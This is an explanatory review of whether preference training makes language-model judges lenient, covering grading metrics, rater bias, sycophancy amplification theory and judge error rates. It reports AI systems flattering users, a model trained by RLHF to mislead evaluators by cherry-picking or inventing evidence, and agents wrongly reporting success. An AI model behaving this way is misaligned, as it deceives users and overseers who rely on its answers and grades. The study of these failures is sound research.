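# Does Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Make Language Models Lenient Graders?

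## Model-based grading, preference training and the meaning of leniency

Model-based grading means using one AI model to assess the work of another. Developers use it when people cannot mark the work fast enough and a simple program, such as one that compares a number with an answer key, cannot mark it at all. The usual grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted with the task, the work and marking instructions. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

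Such judges sometimes pass work that has plainly failed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from WebArena, which tests how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) can use websites. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and WebArena's LLM judge marked the reply correct.

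LLM judges tend to err towards leniency. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models judge the work of computer-using agents, and wrongful passes outnumbered wrongful fails three to one. One possible explanation is preference training, in which developers take a model that can already predict text and train it further on people's choices between answers. If people tend to choose the more agreeable answer, the model learns to be agreeable, and it may then give bad marks too rarely when it grades. The question is whether preference training causes the leniency or something else does. The judge may fail to see the error, or its prompt may be vague about what counts as a pass. Each of these causes would call for a different repair.

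### The forms of grading and their uses

In the simplest form of model-based grading, the judge reads the task and the work, often with a reference answer, and returns a verdict. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the judge chooses between "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect", and only a fully correct answer earns credit. Judges can also give numerical scores. Sun and colleagues asked their judges to rate each successful run at 0, 0.5 or 1 for efficiency (how few steps the agent wasted) and again for what they call alignment (whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for).

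In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A reward model instead takes a request and a single answer and outputs one number predicting how much people would like that answer. It usually writes no reasons and needs no marking instructions, because its standard comes from its training.

Graders of all these kinds do three main jobs. In benchmarks, their verdicts produce a success rate and their choices produce a ranking of models. They also filter training data. Sun and colleagues built a corpus of nearly 100,000 judgments by having several strong judges grade each agent run and keeping only the runs on which the judges were close to unanimous. Labelling at that scale by hand was impractical, since the 1,019 runs in their benchmark had already taken about 800 hours of human work.

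The third job is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and the developer's software strengthens whatever earned a high reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), a judge decides from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent finished the task. The agent's reward is that decision, corrected for the judge's estimated error rates. A wrongful fail mostly slows learning, while a wrongful pass strengthens the behaviour that failed. Training also requires far more judgments than human markers could make. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200.

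Model judges can also replace the people whose preferences are used to train a model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an off-the-shelf model compares answers and its choices are used to train another model. A grader's habits can therefore spread to models that are never used for grading.

### From text prediction to preference training

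Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard training sequence. It begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a list of questions is a plausible continuation. Instruction tuning comes next. It still trains the model to predict text, but the examples are now requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict only the answers. After this stage, it replies that the capital is Paris.

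Developers then collect human comparisons, in which people read two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that some instructions ask for evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, while others ask only which answer the person prefers, and that a bare preference need not be evidence about anything. Under the second kind of instruction, an annotator who chooses a kind but mistaken answer over a blunt and accurate one because they like it better has done the job properly.

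Developers use the comparisons to train the reward model. They usually start from the instruction-tuned model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to give the answer people chose a higher number than the one they rejected. In the last step, policy optimization, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The term "preference training" covers both RLHF and DPO.

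Most current models go through further training. Lambert describes a newer stage that rewards a model for answers that a program can verify as correct, as in mathematics, and developers now mix and repeat these stages in many orders. An aligned model, meaning one that has been through instruction tuning and usually preference training as well, therefore differs from its base model in several ways at once. If it also grades more generously, that alone does not show that preference training is the cause.

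### What counts as lenient

Leniency is a systematic tendency to accept wrong work, or to score work higher than careful human graders do. A judge that errs equally often in both directions is unreliable but not lenient, and a judge that gives high marks to excellent work is correct. Leniency can therefore only be established by comparing a judge's grades with an outside standard.

Two rates summarize a judge's verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct work that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong work that it rejects. Some papers, including *OSReward*, call these success recall and fail recall. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide leniency almost completely. Suppose, for example, that four judges each grade the same 100 pieces of work, of which 90 are correct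 and 10 are wrong.

| Judge | Correct work accepted (of 90) | Wrong work rejected (of 10) | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Even-handed | 72 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Severe | 45 | 10 | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Tosses a coin | 45 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 90%, ten points higher than the even-handed judge, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

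Real test sets are often this lopsided. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check computer-written feedback on students' programs, and only about 7.5% of that feedback was invalid. A checker that accepts 96% of the valid feedback and catches only a quarter of the invalid would still be right about 91% of the time. They found roughly this pattern and call it "agreeableness". A test set made up mostly of failures can also make an overly harsh judge look accurate. In the hard subset of *OSReward*, 70% of the runs failed, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70%, about as well as the best real judge did.

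Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by balanced accuracy, and give an example in which it ranks two judges differently from plain accuracy. The judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 answers, 8.3% of which contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable answers, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had the higher accuracy (90% to 85%) even though it missed far more violations, but A had the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

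Balanced accuracy has a blind spot of its own, which is direction. The severe judge in the table scores 75%, and so would its opposite, a judge that accepted all the correct work and half of the wrong. An early definition of leniency bias fills the gap. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, suppose that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub>, and that in the remaining cases it answers "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, whatever the work is like. This gives

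TPR = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

TNR = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>)

Adding the two lines and subtracting 1 leaves P<sub>c</sub> = TPR + TNR − 1, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J and that ranks judges exactly as balanced accuracy does. Solving for the other unknown gives

P<sub>+</sub> = (1 − TNR) / [(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)]

which is the rate of wrongful passes as a share of the two error rates combined. So P<sub>c</sub> measures how well the judge tells good work from bad, and P<sub>+</sub> measures which way it falls when it does not. In the table, P<sub>+</sub> is 1 for the judge that accepts everything, 0 for the severe one, and 0.5 for both the even-handed judge and the coin. Thakur and colleagues found values well above 0.5 for most of the judges they tested. The model is crude, since real judges do better on some kinds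 of error than on others, but it keeps skill and generosity apart, and the argument about preference training is mainly about generosity.

### Faults that look like leniency

Score bunching is the use of a few scores for most work, whatever its quality. A judge can be lenient without bunching, for example by adding one point to every mark, and it can bunch without being lenient, for example by giving everything seven out of ten when the human average is also seven. The two often occur together at the top of the scale. In *OSReward*, the judges gave nearly every successful run the highest rating for alignment. Human annotators gave that rating to 380 of 439 such runs, so the high ratings were mostly justified, but the judges had trouble identifying the other 59. The best of the strong judges scored 58.7% on a measure that weights both rating levels equally and gives 50% for a constant answer.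 Across the two scales together, the judges ranked runs better than they labelled them, so part of the error came from where they set the cutoff between ratings.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests for this by simulating a user who holds an opinion and counting the model as sycophantic if it ends up on that user's side. A sycophantic grader would praise an essay for a proud author and condemn the same essay for someone who disliked it. Its errors depend on the user's opinion, whereas a lenient grader passes bad work even when nobody has expressed one. Preference training could plausibly produce both habits, which is why people confuse them, but evidence of sycophancy is at most indirect evidence of leniency.

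Judges can also accept bad work because they are unable to find its errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges can tell real successes from runs in which the agent wrongly reports success. It measured the probability that a judge rates a random real success above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. Across five judge models and varied prompts, no score exceeded 0.65 on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Giving the judge the full task specification did not help; Claude Sonnet's score went from 0.640 to 0.632. This measure does not depend on the pass mark, the level of quality at which a judge switches from rejecting to accepting. A judge that separates good from bad this poorly can become stricter by raising its pass mark, but it will then reject a great deal of good work too. Inability and leniency also compound each other, because a judge that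 cannot see errors is often in doubt, and Thakur and colleagues concluded that judges in doubt tend to answer "correct".

A judge can seem skilled when it is only strict. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a mid-sized judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left that reply unchanged, so the judge had no evidence of them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, and it flagged the matching clean runs at the same rates. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs. A low TNR may likewise reflect what the judge was shown and what its prompt asked for more than any reluctance to criticise.

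A grading system can appear lenient even when its LLM judge has flagged problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate did not use the LLM judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate had passed all 125. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found a similar gap within judges themselves, which write sophisticated critiques and then base the score on surface features of the text.

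### Why a pairwise choice cannot show leniency

A verdict or a score can be too generous because it measures work against a standard, but a pairwise choice only compares two answers, so leniency that raises both ratings cancels out. Suppose a stern judge would rate two poor answers 3 and 2 out of 10, and a lenient judge would rate them 8 and 7. Both judges pick the same winner, and neither has to decide whether it is any good. An option to declare both answers unacceptable would bring the standard back. Biases that favour one answer over the other still affect the choice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), LLM evaluators preferred the more sycophantic of two answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so roughly half the time.

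This limits what some of the best-known evidence for LLM judges can show. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews that evidence and cites the finding that GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more closely than individual human raters did on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers. A judge could agree with people on every such comparison and still give a passing grade to every failing piece of work it graded individually.

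Reward models have the same indeterminacy because they learn from comparisons. As Lambert notes, adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so training does not determine what a score of 4 means. Calling a reward model generous therefore requires a reference point, such as a cut-off for acceptable work or a set of human marks on the same scale.

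## How preference training could teach a model to avoid criticism

The argument that preference training produces lenient graders has four steps. First, people who compare answers tend to choose the more agreeable one. Second, the reward model fitted to their choices scores agreeable answers higher. Third, policy optimization makes such answers more common. Fourth, the model stays agreeable when it moves from chatting to grading. The evidence for the first step is mixed, the second and third follow mathematically from their assumptions, and very little direct evidence supports the fourth.

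### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what raters prefer in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's own beliefs. A regression on those labels correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

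The same team showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed as persuasively as a model could. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so their own pride was not at stake. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may simply be a failure to notice the error.

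RLHF can make that failure more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human evaluations of such arguments. Hired evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Their approval rate rose by 6 percentage points after RLHF, although the model was barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, which means their TNR, the measure used for judges, fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. When the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes instead, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and on a programming task it rose by 18.3 points. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting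 evidence, among other tactics.

The lenient graders in that experiment were people, so it isn't direct evidence of how a preference-trained model grades. But it does show one way leniency can enter the labels. If developers collect new comparisons from raters who have become easier to fool, the next reward model is trained on those raters' mistakes. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems.

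More recent evidence weakens the claim that raters broadly prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, the one Sharma and colleagues used. An LLM grader rated each reply on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

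| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable claims about the same | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. When one reply was more validating, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of this preference is harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it could still do damage, because a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may learn to agree whether or not a claim is valid.

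There is some evidence that people dislike criticism more than they enjoy flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini four personalities, then had about 400 people discuss policy with it or get its feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the two deliberately flattering versions significantly above the unmodified model. This difference matters for grading because a judge can be lenient by withholding objections, without giving excessive praise. However, the unmodified model already sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so extra flattery may have had little room to improve its ratings.

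The best-known case from a deployed product is the GPT-4o update of spring 2025. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy down. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also blamed ChatGPT's memory feature for strengthening the effect, and the company had run no test aimed at excessive agreeableness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users in trials liked it and OpenAI went ahead.

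The company made this diagnosis after the fact, and the update had changed several things at once. If the diagnosis is right, it supports the argument that preference training encourages agreement when the feedback comes from users rating replies to their own messages. But the older reward had been restraining the behaviour, which is evidence against extending the argument to all preference training. The effect depends on whose preferences the training uses and how much weight they get.

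### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small lean among raters can become a large change in a model. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption in reward modelling, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of winning a comparison. For two answers y and y′ to the same request,

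P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(y) − r(y′))</sup>)

where r is the reward. Solving for the rewards gives

r(y) − r(y′) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

so an even split means equal rewards, and a 90% preference means a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

Policy optimization then seeks the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. (Shapira and colleagues call this starting point the base policy, but in practice it is usually an instruction-tuned model.) The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, divided by a number β. A larger β makes it cheaper to move away. The best policy has an exact form:

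π(y) = π<sub>0</sub>(y) × e<sup>βr(y)</sup> / Z

Here π<sub>0</sub>(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. On this account, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already give.

Suppose a student submits a flawed essay and says they are proud of it. For simplicity, assume that every reply either praises or criticises the essay, and that all replies of the same kind get the same reward. If raters prefer praise 55% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. With β = 5, the formula multiplies the odds of praise by e<sup>5 × 0.20</sup>, or about 2.7. A starting model that praised the essay in 40% of its replies, or at odds of 2 to 3, ends with odds of about 1.8 to 1, which means it praises the essay in about 65% of replies. If raters had instead preferred criticism 55% of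 the time, praise would have fallen to about 20% of replies.

| β | Odds of praise multiplied by | Share of praise, from 40% | Share of praise, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 65% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 55 | 97% | 36% |

The essay is a special case of a general theorem. Let g be any feature of an answer, equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Training changes the frequency of the feature by

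change = Cov(g, e<sup>βr</sup>) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>). In this expression p is the share of answers that had the feature to begin with, m<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>βr</sup> among those answers, and m<sub>0</sub> is the average among the rest. If critical replies to the essay have a reward of 0, then p(1 − p) is 0.24, the difference in averages is 1.73 and Z is 1.69, which gives a rise of about 0.245. That is the increase from 40% to 65%.

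With a small β, the theorem reduces to what Shapira and colleagues call a mean-gap condition: agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Strong optimization (a large β) is less predictable, because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose critical replies all score 0, while praising replies score −0.1 except for one in a hundred that scores 2. Criticism has the better average, and at β = 1 praise falls from 40% to 39% of replies. At β = 5 it rises to 99%, and nearly all of it is the kind that scores 2. A reward model could therefore give criticism the higher average reward and still push a model toward praise. Best-of-N sampling, in which the developer has the model write N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, behaves similarly. Its effect depends on which kind of answer is overrepresented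 near the top of the reward scale, and this matters more as N grows.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in average reward between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on a request as the average of ln[P / (1 − P)] over all such pairs, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. They prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices perfectly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive. If the fit is imperfect, agreeing answers still get a higher average reward whenever the bias is large enough to outweigh the error in fit.

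Even if raters choose praise over criticism in most comparisons, critical replies can have the higher average reward, because a few very good ones can outweigh a widespread mild preference for praise. Suppose that raters choose praise 60% of the time when the criticism is ordinary but only 1% of the time when it is outstanding, and that one critical reply in ten is outstanding. Praise then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the critical replies have the higher average reward.

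If raters do lean towards agreement, collecting more labels does not help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from rater to rater. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise the same about the effects of stress on annotators, but have yet to test it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies, since a rater who shares a misconception will tend to reward agreement with it. This fits the GPT-4o episode and the 23.4-point gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies to their own requests. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and across all claims Chatbot Arena had a slightly smaller gap than HH-RLHF.

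### Why confidence protects a model

The factor p(1 − p) is greatest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always answers one way. In the essay example, a starting model that praised the essay only 1% of the time would do so 2.7% of the time after training with β = 5. The odds of praise still nearly triple, but praise remains rare because it was so rare to begin with. A starting model's confidence does not prevent a large shift if the training pressure is unlimited, as the last row of the table shows.

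If the habit does carry over to grading, this suggests that the leniency would be concentrated in doubtful cases, such as a long proof with one weak step. A judge that clearly detects an arithmetic error should reject the work with or without preference training. Thakur and colleagues found that judges in doubt tend to answer "correct", which fits this pattern. This is weak support, though, because anything that makes a judge more likely to accept work will have its largest effect on cases the judge is unsure about.

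### Does optimization amplify agreement in practice?

The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and real training has neither. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favour agreement with a user's error on a substantial minority of requests, but the evidence from trained models is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, through reinforcement learning. Two kinds of sycophancy increased: feedback that follows the user's tastes, and repetition of the user's mistakes. When they instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, repetition of mistakes became less common, and so did wrong answers that matched the user's suggestion. They also noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

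Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a cleaner test of amplification, using an LLM judge in place of human raters. They chose 20 values that sound admirable, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write marking instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on instructions that favoured it and another on instructions that favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained to favour the values wrongly agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often than the copies trained to favour the opposites. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Optimization therefore amplified an unintended incentive, but the effect was small, and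 the team had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a repair. They consider all the policies that endorse a user's false belief no more often than the starting model did, and pick the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. There is exactly one such policy, and developers could reach it by running RLHF with a corrected reward:

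corrected reward = r(y) − λA(y)

A(y) is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty, λ, is ln(m<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>)/β, or zero if that number is negative. For the essay, λ is 0.20, the same as the reward gap, and praise returns to 40% of replies.

The correction leaves the original 40% in place, so it would stop RLHF from making a model more agreeable but would not make the model stricter. It also depends on a detector that recognises both explicit and implicit agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty makes the smallest change that works, but they did not train a model with it. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

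### Pleasing a user and grading a stranger

The main difficulty with this argument is that the penalty applies only when the user has a belief to endorse, and people who prompt an LLM judge have usually expressed no view of the work.

The covariance theorem still applies, because g can be any feature of an answer, including "passes work that is wrong". But the reason for expecting a positive covariance no longer holds. Raters' bias determines the reward on requests like the ones they compared. If they never compared a pass with a fail on a stranger's exam script, the reward on such requests depends on how the reward model extrapolates. Preference training can cause lenient grading only if something learned from chat extends to a situation with no user to please.

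The simplest possibility is that the model treats the person asking as the author, or at least as someone hoping for a good mark. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and added a statement such as "I wrote" or "I really dislike" the text. The comments became warmer when the user claimed to like the work or to have written it, and colder when the user claimed to dislike it. The colder comments count against the argument, because a model that had learned to avoid criticism in general would not become harsher when the user disliked the work. These assistants had learned to follow the user's cues, which a neutral grading request doesn't contain.

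The effect also seems weaker when a claim is attributed to someone other than the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a test of this that changes "I believe" to "they believe" and leaves the rest of the prompt the same. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that first-person claims induce more sycophancy than third-person ones.

Naming an author other than the user makes little difference to a grader, so if judges are lenient, it is probably not because they favour the named author. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models rate insecure code after being told that they had written it, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. (Ratings shifted considerably when the code really was the model's own output from earlier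 in the conversation, but that is a different bias.) In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to "a person" or to an LLM changed models' agreement with it by less than one percentage point.

Another possibility is that models defer to any claim, whoever made it. A submission asserts that its answer is right, and a deferential judge might accept that. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. They followed it far more often when it came from an apparently reliable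 source such as an expert.

Some prompts in the same experiment stated that the user would see the model's answer, and others that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. However, both versions also stated that the model's score depended only on being correct, which may have suppressed any tendency to please the user.

This finding suggests that deference could well continue when a model grades, since it continues when the user cannot see the answer. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad interpret the behaviour as an excess of a useful ability to revise answers in the light of new information. If so, it need not come from raters' fondness for agreement. The models that adopted users' suggestions most readily also adopted those from reliable sources most readily. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a reliable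 source's 98% of the time, and the figures for Opus 5 were 21% and 27%.

The closest experiment to a direct comparison suggests that models defer much less when judging than in conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a model gave its own answer and the user then replied with the opposing argument. In the other, it saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. Seven models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came from the user, while GPT-4o mini did so more often as a judge. Across all eight, the average was 56.1% in conversation and 43.6% as a judge. When its own answer had been correct, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned it 80.3% of the time in conversation and 43.4% of the time as a judge. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. The models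 were choosing between two answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would be too generous when marking a single piece of work.

Preference training may also instil a warm manner that does not depend on agreeing with anyone, since praise and agreement do not always occur together. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared the praise in a model's reply with what the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's likely ability. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a therapist's shallow moral argument "thoughtful and well-reasoned". Excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of that model's replies and 15.1% of GPT-5.4's. It was far more common where no answer key exists. Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 41.9% of moral arguments and 0.3% of chemistry answers. If this manner carries over to grading, it should inflate grades for essays much more than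 grades for arithmetic.

But in those tests the user was still the author, and to make a model a lenient grader, the manner would have to affect the mark as well as the wording. A judge can write kind comments and still fail the work, just as the judges studied by Song and colleagues wrote probing critiques but based their scores on something else. A direct test would start from a single model and train two copies on preference data that differed only in how raters had treated replies to users' flawed work. Both copies would then grade strangers' work against an answer key. If the copy trained on the kinder ratings passed more of the wrong answers, the habit would have carried over to grading with no user to please.

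## How often LLM judges pass work that is wrong

LLM judges are usually more likely to pass wrong work than to fail correct work, but the size of the gap varies widely. In a 2025 test of programming feedback, most judges passed at least three quarters of the wrong items. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, passed only 11% of the failed runs in a test of computer-using agents, but 62% of the unsound proofs in a test of university mathematics.

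A false acceptance is wrong work that the judge passes, and a false rejection is correct work that it fails.

### Trivia answers

Thakur and colleagues chose an easy marking task so that disagreement among people would not obscure the results. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Thirteen judges were given the accepted answers and marked every response "correct" or "incorrect". Eleven were language models, from the small Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo, and two were simple text-matching rules. On a sample of 1,200 responses, human markers agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so the human marks are a solid standard.

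This experiment is the source of the leniency model introduced earlier, in which a judge is right with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise answers "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>. Ten of the eleven language models had a P<sub>+</sub> between 0.69 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 0.99 (Llama-2 70B). The eleventh, JudgeLM 7B, was trained specifically to grade and had a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.19.

That last figure is probably a mistake, because it does not fit the paper's own scores. Human markers passed 69.8% of the answers. We can use that share, P<sub>c</sub> and P<sub>+</sub> to calculate how many answers a judge passed, then compare the result with the number Thakur and colleagues published for that judge.

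| Judge | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | Pass rate these imply | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 69.7% | 68.6% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 53.5% | 74.5% |

The two Llama judges match almost exactly, GPT-4 Turbo is off by about a point, and JudgeLM is off by 21 points. According to its published estimate, JudgeLM is a severe judge that fails a quarter of the correct answers, yet it passed more answers than the human markers did for eight of the nine exam-takers. A P<sub>+</sub> of about 0.85 would fit its actual pass rate. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that training a model to grade makes it severe.

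Thakur and colleagues also report that the judges closest to human opinion made more false rejections than false acceptances. This seems to contradict a P<sub>+</sub> above one half, but P<sub>+</sub> compares rates, and the other finding compares counts. If s is the share of answers that are correct, then as shares of all answers

false acceptances = (1 − s) × (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

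false rejections = s × (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>)

and false rejections are more numerous whenever s is greater than P<sub>+</sub>. With GPT-4 Turbo's figures and 75% of the answers correct, the model predicts 2.2% false acceptances and 3.0% false rejections. With only half of the answers correct, it predicts 4.5% and 2.0%. The judge has not changed, but there is more wrong work for it to pass.

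This explanation works for GPT-4 Turbo, which passed slightly fewer answers than the human markers and so must have made more false rejections than false acceptances. It does not support the claim for the other two top judges, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B. Both passed slightly more answers than the human markers did, so they must have made more false acceptances than false rejections.

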